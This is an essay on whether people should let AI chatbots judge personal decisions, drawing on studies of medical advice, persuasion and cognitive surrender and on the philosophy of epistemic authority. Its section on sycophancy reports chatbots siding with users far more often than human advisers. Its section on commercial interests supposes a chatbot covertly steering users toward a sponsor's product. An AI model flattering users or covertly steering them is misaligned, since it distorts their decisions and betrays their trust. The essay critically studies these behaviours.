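When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and chose the right response in 56.3 per cent. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases and chose the right response in fewer than 44.2 per cent. They did no better than the control group at choosing the right response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

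Much of the loss happened in the conversation. The models mentioned a relevant condition to between 66 and 73 per cent of users, well below their rate when given the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the transcripts and found that in 16 of them the user's opening message left out important information, which came out later in only seven of those. Users then often failed to pick the right condition from the models' suggestions.

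Comparing the models' scores with the control group's shows that the models knew more medicine than the public, but the models earned those scores on a doctor's complete description of the case. Joan would be giving her own description, at midnight, and might not think to mention that the headache began all at once. To judge whether the chatbot would help her decide better, she needs to know how well the two of them do together when the information comes from her.

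The participants might have done a little better by deferring completely to the models, but they would have accepted many wrong suggestions. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only 34 per cent of these were correct. The participants were also acting out scenarios. Real patients may do better because they can feel symptoms that no scenario mentions and have more reason to keep asking questions, though they may also be more frightened.

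One pair of conversations shows why the severity of errors matters. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room. If we only counted mistakes, that second reply would count the same as advice to make an unnecessary GP appointment.

For personal matters, the best evidence is the UK AI Security Institute's trial of GPT-4o, in which three quarters of those who discussed a personal problem later reported following the advice. To measure whether the advice helped, Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires, including ones on mood, anxiety and satisfaction, into a single well-being score. They then compared the people who had discussed a personal problem with a control group that had discussed hobbies. Everyone had answered questions about their health,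 career or relationships before being randomly assigned to a group, so the hobby group gives a fair idea of how people would have managed without the chatbot's advice.

Right after the conversation, those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. Two to three weeks later there was no detectable difference between the groups. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than people who didn't, but the same was true of people who followed advice about their hobbies, so those who act on suggestions may simply be people who were ready to make a change. Between 6 and 8 per cent of participants developed symptoms of depression or anxiety above the clinical threshold, at similar rates in every group, so the advice doesn't appear to have harmed people in that way.

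The lack of a difference is evidence against large benefits, at least from one 20-minute conversation. It is weaker evidence against the quality of the advice, because people have goals other than well-being. For example, a woman who tells her brother that he must repay a loan may feel miserable for a month and still have been right to do it.

The trial also bears on rare but serious errors. Luettgau and colleagues ran every message through a filter trained on experts' judgements of harmful advice, and on later review 0.09 per cent of the model's messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, which ordinary chatbots don't have, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have received at least one of these messages. Whether that rate, just under 1 per cent, is low enough depends on what those 22 people would have lost by following the advice, as it did with Joan's insurance.

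### Advice that takes your side

Sycophancy always biases advice toward what the user already favours, so the errors it causes don't even out over many questions, as random errors can be expected to.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, measured how often 11 chatbots approved of what their users had done. The chatbots, all in use at the time, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, they endorsed the user's actions 47 per cent more often than human advisers did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that the writer was at fault in every post, but the chatbots told the writer that he or she was not to blame in 51 per cent of cases, on average.

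A Reddit vote is an imperfect standard, since the voters have heard only one side and may enjoy condemning people. Cheng and colleagues accept that their human answers reflect American norms and don't claim that those answers define how a chatbot should behave. But the models had the same one-sided account, and the voters found fault with the writer even though such an account should, if anything, favor its writer.

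The researchers ran experiments to find out how this affects people. The study, which Science published in March 2026, had more than 2,400 participants in all. The October 2025 preprint describes two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined themselves as the person the forum had blamed. Some then read an AI reply that took their side, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

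People who discussed a real quarrel with the sycophantic chatbot were about 25 per cent more convinced that they were in the right than those who talked to the other chatbot, and 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. The effects were larger for imagined quarrels, at 62 and 28 per cent. One possible reason is that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less.

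The experiments measured what people said they would do, and the researchers didn't check who later apologised. They also had no comparison group of people who thought about the quarrel alone, so they can't show that asking a chatbot is worse than asking nobody. They do show that after a single conversation, usually about a minor matter, people's stated intentions differed depending on whether the chatbot was sycophantic.

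Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 per cent higher for quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues point out that this gives developers little commercial reason to fix sycophancy, and that training on users' approval could make it worse. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) quotes Cheng on the models' usual behaviour: "AI advice does not tell people that they’re wrong". In the AI Security Institute's trial, sycophancy overall had no detectable effect on whether people followed the advice, though an exploratory analysis linked flattery in particular to following it more.

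Suppose Joan tells a chatbot about a row with her manager, describes him as petty, and asks whether she was right to walk out of the meeting. If it says "yes", she can't infer much, because it might well have told the manager he was right too, had he asked. Even if the chatbot was right about her pension and her boiler, it could be a worse judge of a question like this than a blunt colleague who was in the room.

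### Newer models and signs of benefit

Companies have released far more capable systems since GPT-4o, and some of the faults these studies found may have shrunk. A model that asked more questions could recover some of the facts that Bean's participants left out, and developers can train a model to disagree more. But greater capability doesn't guarantee better advice. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared AI answers to requests for well-being advice with the most popular human answers on Reddit. They ranked the AI answers higher overall, but preferred GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy. Again, the experts rated the replies, and the study didn't measure what happened when people followed them.

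The AI Security Institute's trial provides some evidence of benefit. Participants whose chatbot had received their personal details reported slightly higher well-being two to three weeks later than those whose chatbot had none, and they followed its advice a little more often (77.7 against 73.6 per cent). Their well-being was still no higher than that of people who had talked about hobbies. Luettgau and colleagues think the personal details probably reduced the bad effects of discussing a problem rather than improving well-being. They also cite earlier experiments in which talking with an AI briefly improved people's mood, whether or not it gave them advice.

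The evidence on financial advice is more encouraging. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* describes research by Taha Choukhmane, who found that people who followed AI advice would come closer to saving, spending and investing as standard economic models recommend. The advice was weaker in some areas, including how to adjust spending after a sudden loss of income, when Joan would most need help. It also varied with how people asked. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that prompts differed by gender, financial knowledge and experience with language models, so the people who most need good advice might not get it.

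Choukhmane judges saving decisions against what an economic model recommends. He didn't follow savers for thirty years to see how they fared. His standard is reasonable for many people, since most of us save less than we think we should, but it assumes that the saver shares the goals built into the model. A saver might knowingly spend more now because her father is still well enough to travel, and by this standard that would count as a mistake unless someone had included his health in the model.

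### Having a child

Joan can at least say what she wants her money for. Some choices are harder to judge because they change the person who would judge them.

Joan's sister is thirty-six and can't decide whether to have a child. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses this choice in *Transformative Experience* (2014). On the usual account of rational choice, you weight how good each possible outcome would be for you by its probability, then take the option with the highest expected value. Paul argues that someone who has never had a child can't do this by imagining parenthood, because she can't know what it is like until it happens to her. Having a child may also change what she cares about most. Paul calls an experience transformative when it teaches you something you could only learn by having it and also changes what you care about most.

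Which choice is better for the sister depends on which of her preferences are used, as some invented numbers show. She now rates a life with a child 5 out of 10 and a life without one 7. If she has a child, she will come to love it and will rate the two lives 9 and 3. If she doesn't, she will grow more attached to her work and friends and will rate the two lives 4 and 8. Suppose a system predicts all of this correctly. She should not have a child according to her present preferences or those she would have if she stayed childless, but she should according to those she would have as a mother. She will later think she chose well whichever she chooses.

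The mother's 9 and the childless woman's 8 reflect different values, so the higher score need not mean a better life, and it isn't enough reason to tell the sister to have the child. To put both scores on one scale, the system would need a standard that neither woman holds, and the sister might have no reason to accept it.

One natural reply to Paul is that the sister can ask parents what parenthood is like instead of imagining it. A chatbot has learned from the accounts of a great many parents. The speed-dating study suggests that other people's reports can predict our reactions better than our own imagination does, so these accounts help with the difficulty of knowing what parenthood would be like. They help much less with the change in values. Parents who say they are glad they had children are judging by values that parenthood helped to give them, and people who are glad they didn't are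 judging by their own values.

Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether to have such an experience by asking whether they want to discover the life it would bring. The sister would ask whether she wants to find out who she would become as a mother. A system might guess her answer correctly, but it has no track record that could show its answer is better than hers, because nothing independent of her could count as a success.

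A chatbot could still estimate many things relevant to the decision better than she can, such as how her chances of conceiving will change by the time she is thirty-nine, or what a nursery place costs. And some options are bad by every set of values she might have. If she is thinking of having the child with a boyfriend who has twice emptied her bank account, a chatbot that advised against it would be right by her present preferences and by both sets of later ones.

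## How a person could know that the system is the better judge

Even if a chatbot is better than Joan at judging employers, the second premise requires her to have good reason to believe that it is. This is easy with driving, because anyone who drives a little can recognise a good driver. But Joan lacks most of the knowledge she would need to assess a career adviser.

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson should decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. She can't check who is right, because if she could, she wouldn't need either of them. Goldman thinks she can use five kinds of indirect evidence: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests, and their track records.

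Joan is in a more awkward position than Goldman's layperson because she is one of the two parties she has to compare. She can never discover that the chatbot is the better judge if she counts it as wrong whenever it disagrees with her. But if she counts it as right whenever it sounds sensible, she will soon conclude that it is better whether or not it is.

### Arguments and displayed reasoning

Goldman allows that a layperson who can't follow the experts' arguments may still learn something from how the debate goes. If one expert keeps answering objections and the other stops answering, that favours the first a little, though it may only show who has had more practice at debating. This clue is almost useless with a chatbot. If Joan objects that the smaller company might fold, the chatbot will give her a prompt and orderly answer, as it would have done for her objections to staying if it had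 told her to stay.

She could ignore how the advice is delivered and look at the reasons given for it. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested whether people do this. They gave 663 UK adults an everyday dilemma, such as whether to sell an old laptop to an uncle for the $200 already agreed or to a stranger online for $300. Participants marked their view on a 100-point scale, talked with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and then read its advice to take the selfish option. One group read good reasons for the advice, another read only the recommendation, padded with a restatement of the dilemma, and a third read absurd reasons, including one about laptops becoming sentient.

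A recommendation with good reasons persuaded people no more than one with no reasons. Across those two groups, the average view moved about eight points towards selling online. A recommendation with absurd reasons moved people about seven points the other way. Landes and colleagues conclude that people deferred to the recommendation as long as nothing in it looked obviously wrong.

Another possible explanation is that $100 is an obvious reason to sell to the stranger, so a bare recommendation may have prompted people to think again and supply the reasons themselves. The result would be more worrying if it also held for dilemmas where the good reasons were hard to think of. It also doesn't seem to be limited to advice from machines. *Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, also found that they accepted a chatbot's moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, even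 when they believed the adviser was human.

In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, participants found a nurse's advice somewhat more credible than an AI's, but whether the advice was intuitive mattered more. Whether advice fits her expectations is an unhelpful test for Joan, because a better judge is most useful to her when it tells her something she doesn't expect.

Many chatbots now also display what looks like their thinking. Developers train models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because this improves the final answer. The steps do not necessarily describe how the model reached that answer, and users often see only a summary or a label such as "evaluating". *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that the display makes a system seem to think, while a widespread belief in the superiority of machines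 makes it seem to think better than we do. The paper cites a study in which AI explanations contradicted known medical facts, and some participants remarked that "the model must know something I don't". That response would be sensible from someone who already had good grounds for thinking the model superior, but the explanation these participants saw was evidence that it was not.

Lack and colleagues present an argument but no experiment of their own, and they concede that the evidence outside medicine is largely anecdotal. They want to discourage people from asking models for reasons at all, which goes too far for someone in Joan's position, because a reason she can check is useful to her whether or not it produced the verdict. Their case is much stronger against treating a model's visible reasoning as proof that its verdict is sound.

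### Credentials and second opinions

Joan trusts her doctor partly because medical experts have examined and licensed him. A chatbot's nearest equivalent is its results on published tests, which seldom cover what she wants to ask. The models that Bean and colleagues studied scored well on complete medical scenarios but gave little help to people who described the symptoms themselves. Lack and colleagues warn against the fallacy of composition, which they describe as inferring broad competence from success at a narrow task. Joan makes this mistake when she trusts the chatbot about her job because it was right about the boiler.

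Joan might instead ask several chatbots and see whether they agree. *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar app, Moot, in which five AI personas debate and vote on a user's life choices. Agreement is weaker evidence the more the chatbots or personas make the same mistakes. Suppose that, before asking, Joan thinks leaving is as likely to be right as staying, and that a chatbot picks the right option 70 per cent of the time. If one chatbot recommends leaving, the chance that leaving is right rises to 70 per cent. If three such chatbots made their mistakes independently and all recommended leaving, the chance would be about 93 per cent. But if two of them always repeated the first, it would stay at 70 per cent.

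Goldman makes the same point about a guru whose followers believe whatever he says, since the number of followers adds no evidence that he is right. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that this principle doesn't always hold, because followers who choose their guru carefully do provide some evidence in his favour. But five personas played by one model wouldn't have chosen that model, and models from different companies can share a fault. Cheng and colleagues tested chatbots from several developers and found that, on average, they sided with users more than human advisers did. Agreement between chatbots is therefore better evidence about the pension rules, where their errors are more likely to differ, than about whether Joan was right to walk out of a meeting.

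### Track records, and whether people use them

Goldman suggests that track records may be the layperson's best evidence. Someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. If the predictions keep coming true, she has good reason to trust the next one, even though she still doesn't understand the astronomy.

Nobody has compiled such a record for most of what people ask chatbots, and the available figures need careful reading. PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a survey in which 19 per cent of 2,000 US adults said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. The survey came from Pearl.com, a professional services platform that may benefit if people distrust chatbots. The figure also doesn't show how much other people gained, or how many would have lost money anyway.

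Washington State University's *AI gets a D* describes a proper test. Researchers gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked it ten times whether research had supported each one. It was right 76.5 per cent of the time in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025. Random guessing would be right half the time, so the 2025 result is only 30 percentage points better than chance.

People may not use an adviser's track record even when they have seen it. In another experiment, Landes and colleagues had 490 people ask GPT-4o for advice on problems someone might face. For half of them, the researchers had secretly told the model to give useless advice. One participant who asked about lazy teammates was told that daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant would help. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless adviser at −33 and the good one at 38. Both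 groups then read the same sensible advice about a dilemma they had already answered. The average view moved by 18.5 points, and the researchers found no sign that the adviser's earlier performance affected the change.

This isn't necessarily irrational, since people can recognise and accept a good point from a bad adviser. But that defence fits poorly with the finding that good reasons added nothing. The participants also said they would be less willing to follow the useless adviser, so they drew the right conclusion from its record but didn't apply it. But three exchanges are a short record, and people might be warier of a system that had cost them money.

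### Confidence after a wrong answer

People might notice a bad answer when they get it. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied what happens when the system's answers are unreliable. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose questions that the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got wrong almost every time. Participants could always decline to answer.

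In the first experiment, people without the AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. In a replication, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. Across the conditions without money at stake, accuracy was 27.5 per cent without the AI and 9.2 per cent with it, so some people must have given up answers they would have got right. Confidence, which only one experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, again when no money was at stake.

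When no money was at stake and the AI's advice appeared without anyone asking for it, people declined to answer only 1 per cent of the questions, compared with 35 per cent without the advice. Paying ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one made people consult the AI slightly less and answer more accurately, but it did little to restore their willingness to say "I don't know".

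The experiments show that people can feel sure after reading an AI's answer even when such answers are nearly always wrong, so Joan shouldn't treat that feeling as evidence that she has found a better judge. The experiments don't measure how often chatbots are wrong. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, often answered most of these questions correctly, though all those tested failed on the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues also don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right. And a wrong answer about a film matters much less than a wrong decision would for Joan, who has a mortgage.

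Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used questions that people could check by thinking, because it might seem unfair to blame people for missing errors about films they half remember. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5p. Most people first think it costs 10p, but then the bat would cost £1.10 and the total would be £1.20.

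Their first experiment had 359 participants. Some worked alone, and others could consult GPT-4o, which the researchers had secretly set up to give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others. People working alone got 45.8 per cent right. Those with the AI got 71 per cent right when it was accurate and 31.5 per cent when it was not. Access to the AI also raised confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, and confidence didn't fall reliably when more of the AI's answers were wrong.

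When people consulted the AI, they followed its right answers 92.7 per cent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 per cent. Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition and reasoning. From this they develop a theory that AI acts as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and reasoning. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) consider that theory open to serious challenges, but the results don't depend on it.

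Shaw and Nave grant that surrender can be sensible when the system is better. Someone with good grounds to think the AI was right 95 per cent of the time would waste effort by checking every sum. The study's participants had no such grounds. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers, so their general trust didn't help them tell when this particular AI was reliable. UC Irvine (2025) found a similar problem outside puzzles, with people generally overestimating how accurate language models' answers were. It also found that explanations conveying the model's uncertainty could help people judge its accuracy better.

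### The Wharton study

Meincke and colleagues' comparison of GPT-4 with Appiah seems more hopeful. They took it to show that people's resistance to AI advice fades once they see how good the advice is, which is how trust ought to develop. Christian Terwiesch, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, that he had stopped reading Appiah's column because he might as well ask ChatGPT.

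The study compared three separate groups, so it couldn't show whether any one person changed their mind. It also showed participants only good advice, and they might have warmed just as much to a fluent but bad reply, in which case their attitude wouldn't have reflected the advice's quality. The experiment with the useless adviser included that comparison, and people's opinions of the adviser depended on its quality, though their decisions about the dilemma did not. From the two studies together, it seems that good advice can improve people's opinion of AI without making them any better at deciding when to follow it.

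Appiah emailed the researchers his own explanation. According to Terwiesch, he credited the model's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Advice near the average of what people think will please most readers and will often be right, but it will be least useful when a person's situation is unusual or the common view is mistaken.

### Why being persuaded proves little

If a chatbot's case for leaving convinces Joan, she may take that as a sign that the case is good. The strength of that sign depends on how often the chatbot would also convince her when it was wrong. We can estimate this for puzzles from Shaw and Nave's experiment. If half of the answers people asked for were right, about 54 per cent of the answers they accepted were right, so being convinced was only weak evidence that an answer was right.

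Landes and colleagues' first experiment shows the same problem for moral advice. GPT-4o wrote a case for each side of six dilemmas, and 189 people read one side or the other. On the whole, those who read the altruistic advice gave more altruistic answers than those who read the selfish advice. GPT-4o could argue both sides of the laptop dilemma, though at most one can have been right about what to do. Whether the advice was attributed to ChatGPT or to a philosopher with a PhD made no detectable difference, although people said they found the philosopher more reliable.

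Marcoccia and colleagues cite a series of studies, including one by Hackenburg and colleagues from 2026, as evidence that language models are exceptionally persuasive, and others that found them persuasive even when spreading misinformation. When a clumsy speaker convinces us, that is some evidence that he is right, because he usually needs the facts on his side to win people over. This evidence weakens as a speaker gets better at persuading people of falsehoods, and it disappears if he could persuade them of anything. A chatbot that became more persuasive without becoming more accurate would therefore give Joan less reason to trust her feeling of having been convinced.

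### A better driver going somewhere else

Skill is also not enough if it serves someone else's goal. Peter drove Joan home because that was where she wanted to go. A taxi driver might know the roads better than Peter, but if a hotel pays him for each guest he brings, he might take her there instead. Valerio Capraro, one of the researchers behind the film experiments, compared AI to a Ferrari, telling IBM Think that it should help people reach the destination but "shouldn't decide what the destination is".

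This is why Goldman includes an expert's interests in his list. For a chatbot, the obvious interests are those of the company that makes it. The company may want Joan to make good decisions, since satisfied customers tend to stay. But it also gains if she comes back more often, and Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot, meaning one that took their side. Constantin describes apps like Moot as making money from the urge to hand over decisions. Such an app would benefit when people bring it choices they could have made well alone.

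Advertising can add another conflict, because a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to keep people talking and to find out what they are about to buy, even if it never lets an advertiser influence an answer. If a labelled advertisement appeared under a reply about savings accounts, Joan could discount it as she would a poster in a bank. Paid influence on the reply itself would be much harder to detect, because she couldn't compare it with the reply she would have received otherwise.

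A good track record wouldn't rule this out. A chatbot could give sound advice on 19 of every 20 money questions and steer people towards a sponsor's product on the twentieth. It would score 95 per cent, so its users would reasonably think it competent and stop checking its answers, which would make the twentieth more profitable. Joan can find out how a company makes its money and what it promises about advertisers, but she can't easily find out whether it keeps the promise. When somebody stands to gain from her choice, she should therefore ask for more evidence than the track record alone.

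### Checks a person can make

Joan can start by keeping a record of how the chatbot's advice turns out. Before she acts, she writes down what it advised, what she would have done without it, and what would count as a good result. Without notes, she will probably remember the boiler and forget the restaurant. She should include advice she ignored when she can find out how it would have turned out.

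A short record is weak evidence that a system is the better judge. Suppose Joan decides correctly 60 per cent of the time on some kind of question, and the chatbot gets 8 out of 10 right. A chatbot no better than Joan would do at least that well about one time in six. If it got 40 out of 50 right, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because a chatbot no better than Joan would do that well far less than one time in a hundred. Rare disasters are even harder to rule out. A system that makes a ruinous mistake in one of every 100 decisions, on average, has about a 60 per cent chance of getting through 50 decisions without one.

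She can check for bias in the chatbot's advice about a quarrel by asking again from the other person's side. She opens a new conversation, with any memory of her switched off, and describes the row as her manager would, including his reasons for calling the meeting. If the chatbot told her that she was right to walk out and now tells "him" that she was wrong, its verdict depended on who was asking. Matching answers wouldn't show that the chatbot is a good judge, because it might blame the same person both times and be mistaken. The check also works only if she can describe her manager's view fairly, which may be hard in the week of the row.

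Joan can also ask for the best case for each answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tried this with people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In one of their two studies, arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. But none of the methods they tested had an overall advantage, so Joan shouldn't expect the second argument to help every time. It is probably most useful when she already has reason to doubt the first answer.

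She can also test the chatbot on a subject she knows. She has worked in a payroll office, so she could ask it about payroll and include a question with a mistake in it, such as a deduction that no longer exists, to see whether it notices. If it does badly, she should also trust its advice on tax and pensions less. Doing well on payroll questions is much weaker evidence that it can give her good career advice, because her career question is of a different kind from the ones she can check.

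To get closer to that question, Joan could use an old decision whose outcome she knows. Eleven years ago she had to choose whether to join her present firm. Her sister could write up the situation as it looked then, since Joan would find it hard not to hint at what happened next. Joan could then see what the chatbot recommended and which problems it predicted. If it warned about something that did go wrong, and that Joan had missed at the time, that would be a better reason to take its view of the new offer seriously than any fluent argument, though it would still be only one case.

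## How much weight a better judge's verdict should get

Suppose Joan's checks on many questions of one kind show that the chatbot is right 90 per cent of the time and she is right 70 per cent of the time. She has good grounds to think it the better judge of such questions, but she still has to decide what to do when they disagree. According to the third premise of the argument for deferring, the chatbot's verdict should settle the matter.

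Some philosophers hold the preemption view, on which a better judge's verdict replaces your own reasons instead of being added to them. On the total evidence view, the verdict is strong evidence that you weigh with everything else you know. In practice, Joan should do the same thing on either view more often than the dispute between them suggests. Where the views differ, a lot depends on how well she can tell when she has information that the system lacks.

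### From political authority to belief

The preemption view began in political philosophy. When you do something because a government tells you to, you seem to set aside your own judgement, which the anarchist philosopher Robert Paul Wolff thought was never right. Joseph Raz answered him with the normal justification thesis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) quotes in full. According to the thesis, the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would probably comply better with the reasons that apply to you if you accepted their directives as binding and tried to follow them than if you tried to follow those reasons directly. These must be reasons you have apart from the directives, since otherwise an order could help to justify itself.

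For example, a citizen already has reason to pay a fair share towards public services, but he would probably work out that share badly on his own, so he does better by paying what the tax office asks. Raz adds that directives should rest on reasons people already have, and that they replace those reasons when people decide what to do. This kind of authority covers only the people who would do better by following the directives, and only the matters on which they would. Raz also makes an exception for matters where deciding for yourself is more important than deciding well.

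This theory fits a chatbot badly in two ways. First, Raz thought that governments get much of their authority from coordinating people, as when everyone benefits from following one set of traffic rules. A chatbot that advises Joan about her job coordinates nobody, so she has reason to follow its verdict only if it is likely to be right. Second, Stephen Darwall imagines an investor who would do better by following her financial adviser's instructions than by choosing for herself. The adviser seems to have authority over her on Raz's thesis, but she wrongs nobody if she ignores him, and he has no standing to demand that she comply. Raz could reply that the adviser's recommendations apply only if she wants more money. Joan doesn't have to settle this dispute, because the argument for letting AI decide requires only that she would do better by treating the chatbot's verdict as final, not that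 she owe it obedience.

Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's theory from action to belief in a 2012 book. *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger 2022), a survey of the debate that followed, quotes two versions of her thesis. On the first, I should treat someone as an authority when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what she believes than by working it out myself. On the second, I should do so when I conscientiously judge that a belief I take from her is more likely to survive my own careful reflection than one I work out myself. On both, her believing something is a reason for me to believe it that "replaces my other reasons". I don't have to forget those reasons, but I stop using them to decide what to believe.

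According to a review of *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zagzebski allows that an object or even a strategy could be an authority, so her theory doesn't rule out a chatbot. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren agrees with her that authorities give us preemptive reasons for belief, but he thinks political and epistemic authorities differ too much for a version of Raz's thesis to explain why believing on authority is rational.

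### The track-record argument

The main argument for preemption is also Raz's, and it appeals to track records. For Joan's questions it goes like this:

1. On questions of this kind, the chatbot is right more often than Joan.
2. If she accepts its verdict every time, she will be right as often as it is.
3. If she lets her own reasons count, they will sometimes lead her to reject its verdict.
4. When she rejects its verdict, she will be wrong more often than if she had accepted it.
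5. So she can be right as often as the chatbot only if its verdict replaces her own reasons.

Suppose Joan and the chatbot answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, so the chatbot is no more likely to be wrong where she is wrong. They will both be right on 63 questions and both wrong on 3. The chatbot alone will be right on 27, and Joan alone on 7. So they disagree on 34 questions, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those, or 79 per cent.

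If Joan always accepts the chatbot's verdict, she gets 90 questions right. Suppose she finds this humiliating and instead follows her own judgment in half of their disagreements, picked without any special insight. She then gets only 80 right, losing half of what she stood to gain from the chatbot, even though the compromise feels modest and fair to both sides.

Premise 3 is doubtful, though, because Joan can let her own reasons count without ever rejecting a verdict. The chatbot's answer favours one side by 9 to 1. If she disagrees, her view favours the other side by 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds gives 27 to 7 in the chatbot's favour, which is the same 79 per cent. If she agrees, the odds are 63 to 3, and the shared answer is right 95 per cent of the time. Joan weighs everything, as the total evidence view recommends, and her own view changes how confident she is, but she still accepts the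 chatbot's answer every time.

This holds as long as Joan has to choose between "yes" and "no" and both kinds of error are equally bad. Often she can also put off the decision. Suppose she would hand in her notice only if she were at least 90 per cent sure that leaving was right. She would then act on the verdict "leave" only if she had independently reached the same answer. Otherwise she might wait or ask someone else.

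Asking someone else can help a lot. Suppose Joan knows a careers specialist who is also right 90 per cent of the time and whose errors are independent of hers and the chatbot's. If she consults him only about the 34 disagreements and follows his answers, she can expect to get about 31 of them right instead of 27. Her total rises from 90 to nearly 94, and she needs his advice on only a third of the questions. So even someone who should never reject a better judge's verdict on her own authority may have good reason to notice when she disagrees with it.

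### Agreement and double counting

On the strict preemption view, Joan's confidence would be the same whether she had agreed or not. Jäger argued in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that preemption gives especially bad results when you and the authority already agree. You have found another good reason for your belief, yet you are supposed to stop relying on the ones you had. Katherine Dormandy's version of the objection, which Jäger reports in his survey, is that an authority's belief and an independent reason of your own together support a conclusion better than the authority's belief does alone. In Joan's case, the difference is between 90 and 95 per cent. Preemption would also leave her with nothing else to rest her belief on if the chatbot's maker withdrew the model for giving faulty answers.

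Preemptionists reply that this counts the same reasons twice. If Joan wants to leave because of her manager, and the chatbot has taken her manager into account, its verdict already includes her reason. Jäger doubts that anyone can make this reply precise. "The chatbot thinks so, partly because of my manager" is indeed a different reason from "my manager is petty", but I think we can state the preemptionists' worry in terms of errors.

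Suppose Joan is still right 70 per cent of the time and the chatbot 90 per cent, but they tend to make the same mistakes, so both are wrong on 8 questions in 100 instead of 3. They now agree on 76 questions and are right on 68 of them, or 89 per cent. They disagree on 24, and the chatbot is right on 22 of those, or 92 per cent. Joan's agreement no longer makes the chatbot more likely to be right. It would make sense for her to ignore her own view altogether, as preemptionists recommend, because it adds almost no information to the chatbot's verdict.

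This kind of overlap is quite likely when people ask chatbots about their own lives, because the chatbot usually has only the information they give it. If Joan has misread her manager, her account of him will bias the chatbot's answer in the same direction.

### What the authority may have missed

Jäger's second objection is that authorities don't know everything. He retells a story by the philosopher Joseph Bocheński, who had to plan a long flight as a trainee pilot. After careful calculation, Bocheński chose an altitude of 9,500 feet and two waypoints. His instructor, who knew the route by heart, called this nonsense, said 5,500 feet was enough, and told him to use two other waypoints. When Bocheński asked why, the instructor got into his plane without answering and took off. In the end, Bocheński did as he was told.

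He was probably wise to, but he couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered his reasons and found them weak or had never thought of them. The track-record argument doesn't distinguish between these situations, because it is about how often the authority is right on average. If the authority has missed a good reason of yours, that average is a poor guide to whether it is right this time.

Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have defended a version of preemption that allows for this. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* sets out their argument and supports a slightly narrower form of it. Suppose a layperson gives any weight to her own evidence. Her confidence will then differ from the authority's. But she has reason to believe that the authority is better than she is at finding and judging the relevant evidence, and so that its confidence is more accurate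 than hers. It is irrational for her to keep a level of confidence that she has reason to think is less accurate than one she could adopt, so she should give her own evidence no weight.

The argument works only if the authority has already taken the layperson's evidence into account, and Constantin and Grundmann build this condition into their view. They hold that the authority's verdict cancels her evidence from the authority's own field, unless she has reason to believe that the authority ignored it. She may still use evidence from outside the field. In one of their examples, an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible on a certain evening, and a layperson looks up at a clear sky and sees no comet. They say she may trust her eyes, because the astronomer is no longer in a better position than she is to answer that question. Jäger replies that the astronomer would then also lose his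 authority if she did see the comet, which would be odd, since his prediction would have been right. For practical purposes, this disagreement matters less than the fact that all sides agree she may check the sky herself.

That exception makes preemption much less demanding than it first sounded. Any facts Joan relied on that the chatbot never had keep their weight, and the chatbot has probably weighed the facts they share better than she has.

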